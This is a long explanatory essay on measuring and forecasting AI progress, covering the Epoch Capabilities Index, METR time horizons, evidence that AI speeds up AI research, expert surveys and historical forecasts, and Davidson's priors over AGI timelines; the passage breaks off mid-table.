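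Single benchmarks saturate too fast to show changes in the pace of progress. Two measures that last longer are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon.

### How the ECI compares models

Exam designers use item response theory to compare students who sat different papers, and Epoch AI applies the same method to AI models. Every model has an ability θ. Every benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores climb as models improve. The model's expected score is

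1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units below it should score 12%.

A program estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from known scores. It starts with guesses, uses them to predict every score, and adjusts them until the predictions are as close as possible to the real results. According to Epoch AI, an early version did this for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks.

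This makes it possible to compare models that share no benchmark. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scored 50% on a hard one, and a third model scored 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is two units above the old model and two units below the new one, so the new model is four units above the old one.

Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

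### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses human working time as its measure of difficulty. Skilled people do each task first, and METR records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The logarithms make every doubling of task length count equally.

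GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled about every eight months between the first two models and about every four months between the last two.

METR (2026) warns that a five-hour horizon means a model has an even chance of replacing five hours of human work, not that it can work alone for that long. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The estimates are also imprecise. The plausible range for Opus 4.5 was from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

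### How much did the pace change?

Epoch AI first looked for a break in the ECI among models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines to the record score over time, requiring them to meet at the break. In a later analysis, it fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, without requiring the lines to meet.

| | Lines that meet | Separate lines |
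|---|---|---|
| Records covered | December 2021 to late 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Old rate | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
| New rate | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Start of the new trend | April 2024 | September 2024 |
| Level jump | Ruled out by the method | Nearly 5 points |

The old rates differ mainly because the first analysis starts earlier. The record rose from 109 points for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. It rose by only 1.5 points in the next thirteen months. Averaging the two periods gives about 8 points a year. The later analysis starts with GPT-4, so it leaves out most of the fast period.

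Part of the acceleration may therefore be a recovery from a slow year, much as speech recognition recovered after its stall. But the scores before GPT-4 are too uncertain to confirm this. GLaM's score could be between 89 and 116, so even if GPT-4's score were exact, the pace from GLaM to GPT-4 could have been anywhere from 8 to 29 points a year.

The starting dates probably differ because trend lines that have to meet can't include a jump. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was nearly 5 points above the other one, and a continuous line can reach that height only by getting steeper earlier. The jump has mattered much less than the change in slope. At the old rate, 5 points was about nine months of progress, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump.

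The date of the break is uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data for the first analysis, plausible dates ranged from March 2023 to August 2024, and plausible values for the new rate ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one. Two lines scored better than one in 80% to 90% of the resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a more demanding test. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures. One was a straight line, one was the pair of separate lines, one could bend once wherever the data suggested, and five curved upwards, the steepest of them a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data only, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

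The separate lines predicted best on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so the test can't distinguish a single change of slope from a continuing acceleration.

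On the fourth measure, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line predicted progress best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Labs haven't concentrated on training models for those conditions, which might explain why progress didn't speed up. Progress may also have sped up without the test detecting it, since there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

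Estimates of how much the time horizon's growth has sped up vary more. Epoch AI's first analysis found that growth became 40% faster from October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time METR originally reported from seven months to five. But when METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Growth at that rate is about 2.4 times as fast as at the original seven months. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Much of the disagreement about the speedup therefore comes from the choice of tasks and starting date.

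### Did reasoning models cause it?

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, and the timing roughly fits. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Progress sped up most clearly in programming and mathematics, where computers can do this.

But progress also sped up among models without reasoning. In Epoch AI's later data, the top score among them rose 1.4 points between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then another 10 points by February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The second rise works out to about 11 points a year, and it began five months before the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI cautions that the division isn't clean, because developers were also using more reinforcement learning in general and more computing power to answer each question.

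If more reinforcement learning caused the speedup, the faster pace might not last. Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. According to *METR Time Horizons*, growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large.

There was no clear sign of a slowdown by August 2026. Claude Fable 5 set the ECI record of 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend line for reasoning models. No model released by mid-August beat it. The line had risen to 164.5 by then, but the two-point gap was well within the usual scatter. Extending the line to early December gives 169, with a range of 165 to 175. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top of the index.

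METR updated its measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement.

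### Could the measures be misleading?

The strongest reason for doubt is that both measures rely heavily on tasks a computer can mark. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

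These results show that models are worse at messy work, but not whether they are improving at it more slowly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives some evidence that they are. In data from inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, but they do measure the rate of improvement on real tasks.

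Test scores can also miss progress. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez cites METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster, even as AI began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

A related complaint is that a few tasks can determine a model's time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, many of them in cybersecurity and machine learning, which labs deliberately train for. Getting one or two more right could lengthen the horizon considerably. METR has since added longer tasks twice and still found a fast trend, so those 14 tasks can't fully explain it.

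The ECI's units pose a different problem because they depend on the S-curve in its formula. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. If that curve halved every gap above 130 points, the ranking would stay the same but most of the acceleration would disappear. The time horizon helps here because hours of human work have a meaning outside the formula, and its growth sped up as well. The two measures aren't fully independent, though, since people chose the tasks for both with recent models in mind.

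Epoch AI's result does not depend heavily on the uncertain early scores. It found much the same change when it left out the models from before 2023, and its later analysis, which starts with GPT-4, finds a larger one.

Both records begin recently and can't be extended further back. The ECI analysis starts in December 2021, and METR's data start in 2019 with GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds. Deep Blue and XCON couldn't have attempted the tasks. Progress since 2024 has been faster than in the early 2020s, but these measures can't be used to compare it with progress in the 1990s or in the years after AlexNet.

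### When AI does the research

Until recently, AI progress sped up only when people put more into it, such as money, chips, labour or a new idea. A better chess program didn't help anyone build the next one. But a model that can write code and run experiments adds to the research effort behind its successor. Faster progress can then speed up progress further, which no earlier cause of acceleration could do by itself.

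Suppose a gain of 10 points takes 12 months, and each such gain makes research 50% faster. The next 10 points take 8 months, and the 10 after that take 5.3. The times shrink so quickly that any number of steps would fit into three years. But suppose each step is also 50% harder than the one before, because researchers have already found the easiest improvements. Then every step still takes 12 months. So AI accelerates its own progress only if it speeds up research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

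Shortages can also weaken the effect. If researchers have to wait for computers to finish their experiments, faster coding only makes them wait sooner.

For the same reason, doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers can do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the numbers. Progress comes partly from more training compute, growing at a rate c, and partly from better methods, improving at a rate m. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve x times as fast to double the total:

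c + x × m = 2 × (c + m), so x = 2 + c ÷ m

x is 3 if computing and methods contributed equally before, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much as computing. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

Progress in methods in turn depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, progress in methods rises with the square root of the work's speed. For methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, the work must therefore go 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra's own guess is about 10 times, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

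### Evidence that AI speeds up research

In an early 2025 experiment, AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. METR (2026) estimated that by late 2025, AI made developers from that experiment 18% faster, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. For new recruits, the estimated speedup was only 4%. METR thinks the true gain may have been much larger, because the later experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI helped most.

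A small trial in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is closer to AI research. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The two models came out only four months apart. But this was a pilot with one task, and no group worked without AI.

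By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Under METR's (2026) formula for converting code output into overall research speed, an eightfold rise in code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive if coding was half of their work beforehand. This result hardly changes with how easily coding can replace other work.

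Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls, those using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, staff had estimated about 6 times, and even that is twice what the code output suggests, so 12 is probably too high. It is close to Cotra's guess of 10, but both numbers are very rough.

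### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal test scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured on the company's own version of the ECI.

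METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from these estimates that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

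Outsiders can't check most of this and have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster too.

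The published scores are also consistent with a smaller speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, using a different method. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which would normally produce a one-off jump, and Ord's figure is the change in slope that remains after allowing for that jump.

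thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show just a step at Mythos, but points out that the story no longer works once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's data covered three of these, which finished training between July and October.

Epoch AI's public scores give a rough check on whether progress has sped up. Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) and Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), then by 22 points a year between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 (June 2026), which is 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic released no higher-scoring model in the next two months, so extending the series to mid-August lowers the ratio to 1.4.

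Meanwhile, the record across all labs stayed close to a straight line from September 2024 to the summer of 2026, so Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its rivals. A general speed-up could also have begun in models that labs hadn't yet released, in which case it would appear in public scores only later.

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal results are useful because they don't depend on Anthropic's internal data. They found a break in how efficiently models choose experiments in December 2025, soon after the one at Anthropic. This matters for the shortage of computing in Cotra's calculation, since a model that picks better experiments needs fewer of them. But the models' final scores showed no such break. TasteVal is therefore better evidence that AI is reducing the computing time that research needs than that it is finding improvements people would have missed.

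## Can impressions of the pace be trusted?

AI researchers' impressions of past progress have been more accurate than their forecasts, which have been badly wrong. In the 1950s and 1960s, several of the field's founders expected far too much progress, while most forecasters since 2022 have expected too little.

### What experienced researchers noticed

Robin Hanson, the economist who questioned Moravec's case for faster computers, was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. After a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that the areas he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance from their starting point to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few people at the conference with equally long careers roughly agreed, and he kept asking experts he met until 2017.

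Hanson asked about each subfield as people had understood it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, researchers could have defined their subfield in hindsight as whatever had gone well.

| Year | Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
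| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | No answer |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
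| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, but only in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster, but only in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* states that only one respondent saw acceleration, but its own table lists four. Nobody Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed any acceleration, but the last three people who commented on the pace all had. They dated it to the previous two to five years, about when deep learning broke the trend in image and speech recognition. Three people is a small sample, and publicity about those results may have influenced them more than their own work did. Still, they noticed a real change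 within a few years of its start.

### Why similar questions gave 2392 and 2056

Answers like these imply a date for human-level AI if progress continues at the same average rate:

years left = years worked ÷ share covered − years worked

For Mitchell's answer, that is 20 ÷ 0.05 − 20 = 380 years from 2012, or 2392. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives the same year as the median for Hanson's whole survey. The calculation assumes that AI as a whole reaches human level when the median subfield does.

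In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same question in its first Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The researchers reported how long they had worked in their area and what share of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. Applying the formula to their answers gives 2056, which is 336 years earlier.

Much of the gap comes from experience. Hanson asked only people who had spent at least twenty years in their field, and in the 2016 survey such people also gave answers that imply a much later date:

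| Time in the field | Answers | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 2162 |
| Everyone | 107 | 2056 |

AI Impacts offers two explanations: most of the progress may have happened recently, so short careers cover only the fast years, or newcomers may overrate what they have seen. The formula also magnifies any habit of giving round numbers. An answer of "20%" implies another 20 years of work if the researcher has spent five years in the field, but another 80 if they have spent twenty. If people choose a share that sounds reasonable regardless of career length, the forecast mostly reflects how long they have been working.

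Experience doesn't explain the whole gap, since 2162 is still 230 years short of 2392. Hanson's sample included subfields such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers didn't cover. Most of his answers were also older. Chance could account for some of the remaining gap, since one group had eight people and the other about fifteen.

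The 2016 survey also asked respondents whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the field. Of those asked, 67% chose the second half and 10% chose the first. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report splits of 56% to 18% for 2022 and 60% to 17% for 2023. They interpret these answers as a sign that AI progress has accelerated.

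These impressions are weak evidence of a trend break. Either steady exponential growth or recency bias would produce the same answers. The share of respondents reporting faster progress was also higher in 2016 than in 2023.

### How Mitchell's 5% fared

Mitchell's research used puzzles about strings of letters, such as "If 'a' becomes 'ab', what does 'z' become?" No letter follows z, so a good answer is "zy", which runs the alphabet backwards. About ten years after Mitchell gave her estimate, an OpenAI language model solved nine of ten randomly chosen puzzles of this kind in an informal trial. It missed the "z" puzzle, answering "zb".

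Ten puzzles are a small test, and the model's training text may have included similar ones. But AI has also mastered ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles require working out a rule from a few examples. At Mitchell's rate, her subfield should have covered only another 3.5% of the distance in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026.

Her estimate for 1992–2012 may still have been right. Her mistake was to assume that later decades would bring equal amounts of progress. A savings account that starts with $1 and grows by 10% a year takes 121 years to reach $100,000, but only 24 more to reach $1 million. Someone who assumed that every $100,000 would take 121 years would expect the remaining $900,000 to take more than a thousand.

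Computing for AI had been growing in this way, very roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson began his survey. Another 372 years at that pace would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶. All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth couldn't power that much conventional computing, and evolution produced human intelligence with far less computing. So either computing growth will stop long before 2392, in which case the old rate of progress is a poor guide, or AI will have vastly more computing than it should need.

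Someone who thinks a lack of ideas, not computing power, holds AI back can reject this argument, because more hardware doesn't help if nobody knows what to run on it. That position was reasonable in 2012, but it is harder to defend now that so much of the progress in language has come from larger models, more data and more computing power.

### Forecasts that keep moving closer

AI Impacts has also asked researchers directly when AI will reach human level, which it defines as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. It asks separately when machines will be able to do every occupation. These are the years by which respondents put the chance at 50%:

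| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the results of its latest survey round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. The answers are two years old and predate most reasoning models. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the Hungarian news report that gives these dates, adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on.

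The two columns should be close together, since an occupation is made up of tasks, yet they are 56 to 104 years apart. Another change of wording made a large difference. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance by given years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years.

Wording can't explain the 13-year shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023, because Grace and colleagues asked the same questions both times. They also found that researchers at the four conferences they added in 2023 held similar views to those at the original two. But forecasts had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 came out in 2020, and then moved by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT's release. Researchers answered in October 2023, before the speed-up of 2024, so the shift looks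 like a delayed reaction to several years of progress.

These surveys are much sounder than Hanson's conversations. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at major AI conferences, kept the invitation vague and paid people to take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may still attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

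### Which recent forecasts came true?

The 2016 survey included 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander checked them in 2023 and found that the experts had been too early on six and too late on six. They had named the right year for the essay. Levermore (2023) also compared the forecasts with events and judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

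The 2022 experts did much worse on the same list. Nine milestones had happened by the time Alexander checked, all before the forecast date and eight earlier than the experts had thought at all likely. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the experts expected that in 2027. ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey closed, though the experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

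Alexander suspects that many experts pick a number of years that sounds right for how hard a task seems, whatever year they are asked. If a milestone arrives in 2023, someone who always says "about seven years" will have been right in 2016 but about six years off in 2022. The forecasts partly fit this pattern, since the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later in the six years between the surveys.

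Even the 2016 forecasts look worse today. Respondents that year expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. AI had done it by May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but another quarter gave only 30%. AI solved its first, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

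Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

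The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the same error on three benchmarks, including MMLU. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Half of those forecasters, however, expected human-level AI by 2030, so they were unusually bullish.

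Superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the public by 2037.

### The promises of the 1950s and 1960s

In July 1958 the New York Times reported on the perceptron, an early neural network that the US Navy was funding. The Navy expected it eventually to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence," and machines still can't do all of these things.

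Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many of the best-known predictions to their original sources. Herbert Simon, who had built some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, announced in a 1957 talk that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". These are some of the predictions that followed:

| Year | Who | Prediction | What happened |
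|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | It took 40 |
| 1959 | I. J. Good, a mathematician | A "really useful artificial brain" in roughly 13 to 30 years | Nothing close by 1989 |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years | False in 1980 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines will design better machines and transform science by 1978 | False in 1978 |
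| 1967 | Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer | The problem of AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | False in the 1990s |

Some of these predictions were less wild than they sound. In the same 1960 passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and in services that depend on meeting face to face. The most extreme quotation comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained errors, including misspelling the name of the robot it was about and calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

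Most researchers seem to have been more cautious than the famous ones whose optimism people now remember. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first two groups were wrong, but nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected it to take more than 20 years.

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a near-term possibility, partly because the early predictions had failed publicly. One collection of published forecasts has only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. He warns that the collection isn't very diverse, so the small number may partly reflect where people looked for forecasts.

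The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems. In 1982 Fortune magazine asked whether AI was "on the threshold of a breakthrough", but most of the article was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. In 1984 it called expert systems "the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering" and reported hopes for a program that would pool the knowledge of many specialists and outperform any doctor, but said such systems were many years away. That same year, ahead of the funding collapse, AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel where senior scientists urged colleagues to lower expectations before disappointment set in.

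### Is this time different?

Some of today's claims closely resemble the old ones. Good predicted in 1959 that a capable enough machine would design a better one and set off an "explosion". Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Early researchers also wrongly thought that a program that mastered chess would have captured the essence of human thought. People who infer from AI's success in mathematics that it will soon do every job could be making the same mistake, since the best models still fell short of an employee's standard on Epoch AI's own work.

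Sceptics have also made similar complaints in different eras. In 1984 Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank complained that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. LeCun reportedly described AlexNet as the same network he had built in the 1980s, yet it started a decade of rapid progress. Running old ideas on faster machines can therefore lead to rapid progress or to very little.

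The clearest difference is in how forecasts changed over time. In 1962 Good expected machines to surpass people in 16 years, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, 24 years away. In AI Impacts' surveys, the wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The forecasts changed because AI progressed more slowly than Good expected and faster than recent forecasters expected.

Forecasters today also have far more evidence. In 1970, Life magazine described the robot Shakey as able to explore the Moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Nobody could then measure how close such a machine was to human ability. Researchers can now test models on tasks they have timed people doing, and METR has made a first attempt to measure whether AI speeds up AI research, which I. J. Good could only speculate about.

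The failed forecasts of the 1960s are therefore a weak reason to dismiss current ones, because they came mostly from a few people extrapolating from simple demonstrations. But the run of underestimates since 2022 is also short, and comes largely from tasks that computers can grade. Forecasters who correct for it by expecting equally fast progress everywhere could easily overshoot, especially in robotics, where the 2016 experts had already expected too much.

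## Which part of the past should a forecast extrapolate?

A forecast for the next year or two should extrapolate AI's recent pace, because most years contain no break in the trend. A longer-range forecast should also use the longer record, mainly as evidence of how often trends speed up or stall.

A forecast could use the record since 1956, when the field got its name; since 2012, when deep learning took off; or since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Starting in 1956 gives seventy years of data, but for most of that time researchers used methods that have little in common with today's. The systems released since late 2024 all work in roughly the same way, but two years is a very short record.

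For training compute, extrapolating either the long-run trend or the recent one would have led to large errors. In 2010, extrapolating the trend since the 1950s would have predicted about 100-fold growth by 2022, but training compute grew roughly 50 million-fold. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that it had doubled every 3.4 months over the previous six years. At that rate, it would have grown about 300 million-fold by 2026, but the largest training run known by mid-2026 used only about 2,500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

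### Seventy years without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a forecast from very little information. He asked how likely AGI by 2036 should seem to someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had yet built AGI. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

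His starting point was a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events with an unknown chance of happening. After n failed trials, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year of research is a trial, the first year had a 50% chance of producing AGI, and the first ten years had a 91% chance. That is absurd for such an ambitious project, so Davidson replaced the 2 with a number m that the forecaster chooses:

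chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (n + m)

The first trial then has a chance of 1/m. To find the chance that the next k trials all fail, multiply their separate chances of failure:

(n + m − 1)/(n + m) × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) × … × (n + m + k − 2)/(n + m + k − 1)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (n + m − 1)/(n + m + k − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

k ÷ (n + m + k − 1)

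Suppose m is 100 and the forecast covers the ten years from 2026. Counting from 1956, there have been 70 failures, so the chance of AGI is 10/179, or 5.6%. Counting from 2012, there have been only 14, and the chance is 10/123, or 8.1%. Other values of m give these results:

| Chance given to the first year | Counting from 1956 | From 2012 | From 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% | 77% |
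| 1/50 | 7.8% | 14% | 16% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 9.0% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.93% | 0.98% | 0.99% |

The starting date greatly affects the forecast of someone who expected AGI to be easy, but hardly changes the forecast of someone who expected it to take centuries. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. So AI researchers' failure to build AGI since 1956 is weak evidence that they will fail in the next decade. This model gives a very low forecast only if one assumes from the start that AGI is extremely hard.

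Davidson's best guess for the first year was 1/300, and he considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable. He based this on comparisons between AGI and other goals people have pursued. For example, he listed 11 ambitious scientific and technological efforts that had succeeded, which took a median of 75 years, and then adjusted for the failures the list left out. He calls all the comparisons fairly weak.

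The comparison with the best data has since failed. AI Impacts had found that a notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Even if all of djbinder's 100 famous problems had still been open in mid-2026, that rate would imply about 0.3 solutions in six months, but there were 32. The rate was based on a long history of human mathematicians, and it did not predict the pace once AI could do the work.

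### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 1960 involved far fewer people and much less computing than a year today, so it seems odd to count both as one trial. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial.

In the first, a trial is a 1% increase in all the work that AI researchers have ever done, so a faster-growing field completes more trials each year. American research as a whole has grown by about 4.3% a year, and Davidson used 11% for AI, based on the number of published papers. At 11%, a field completes about 2.5 times as many trials a year as at 4.3%. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 years of growth at 4.3%, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With m at 300, the formula gives 40/(159 + 300 + 39), or 8%, twice the result for calendar years.

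In the second, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. This requires converting research into an equivalent amount of compute. Davidson used OpenAI's finding that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute after seven years of better methods, which is about five and a half doublings. The total amount of AI research had doubled roughly once in that period, so he counted one doubling of research as about five doublings of compute.

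These are his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as he saw it in 2021:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
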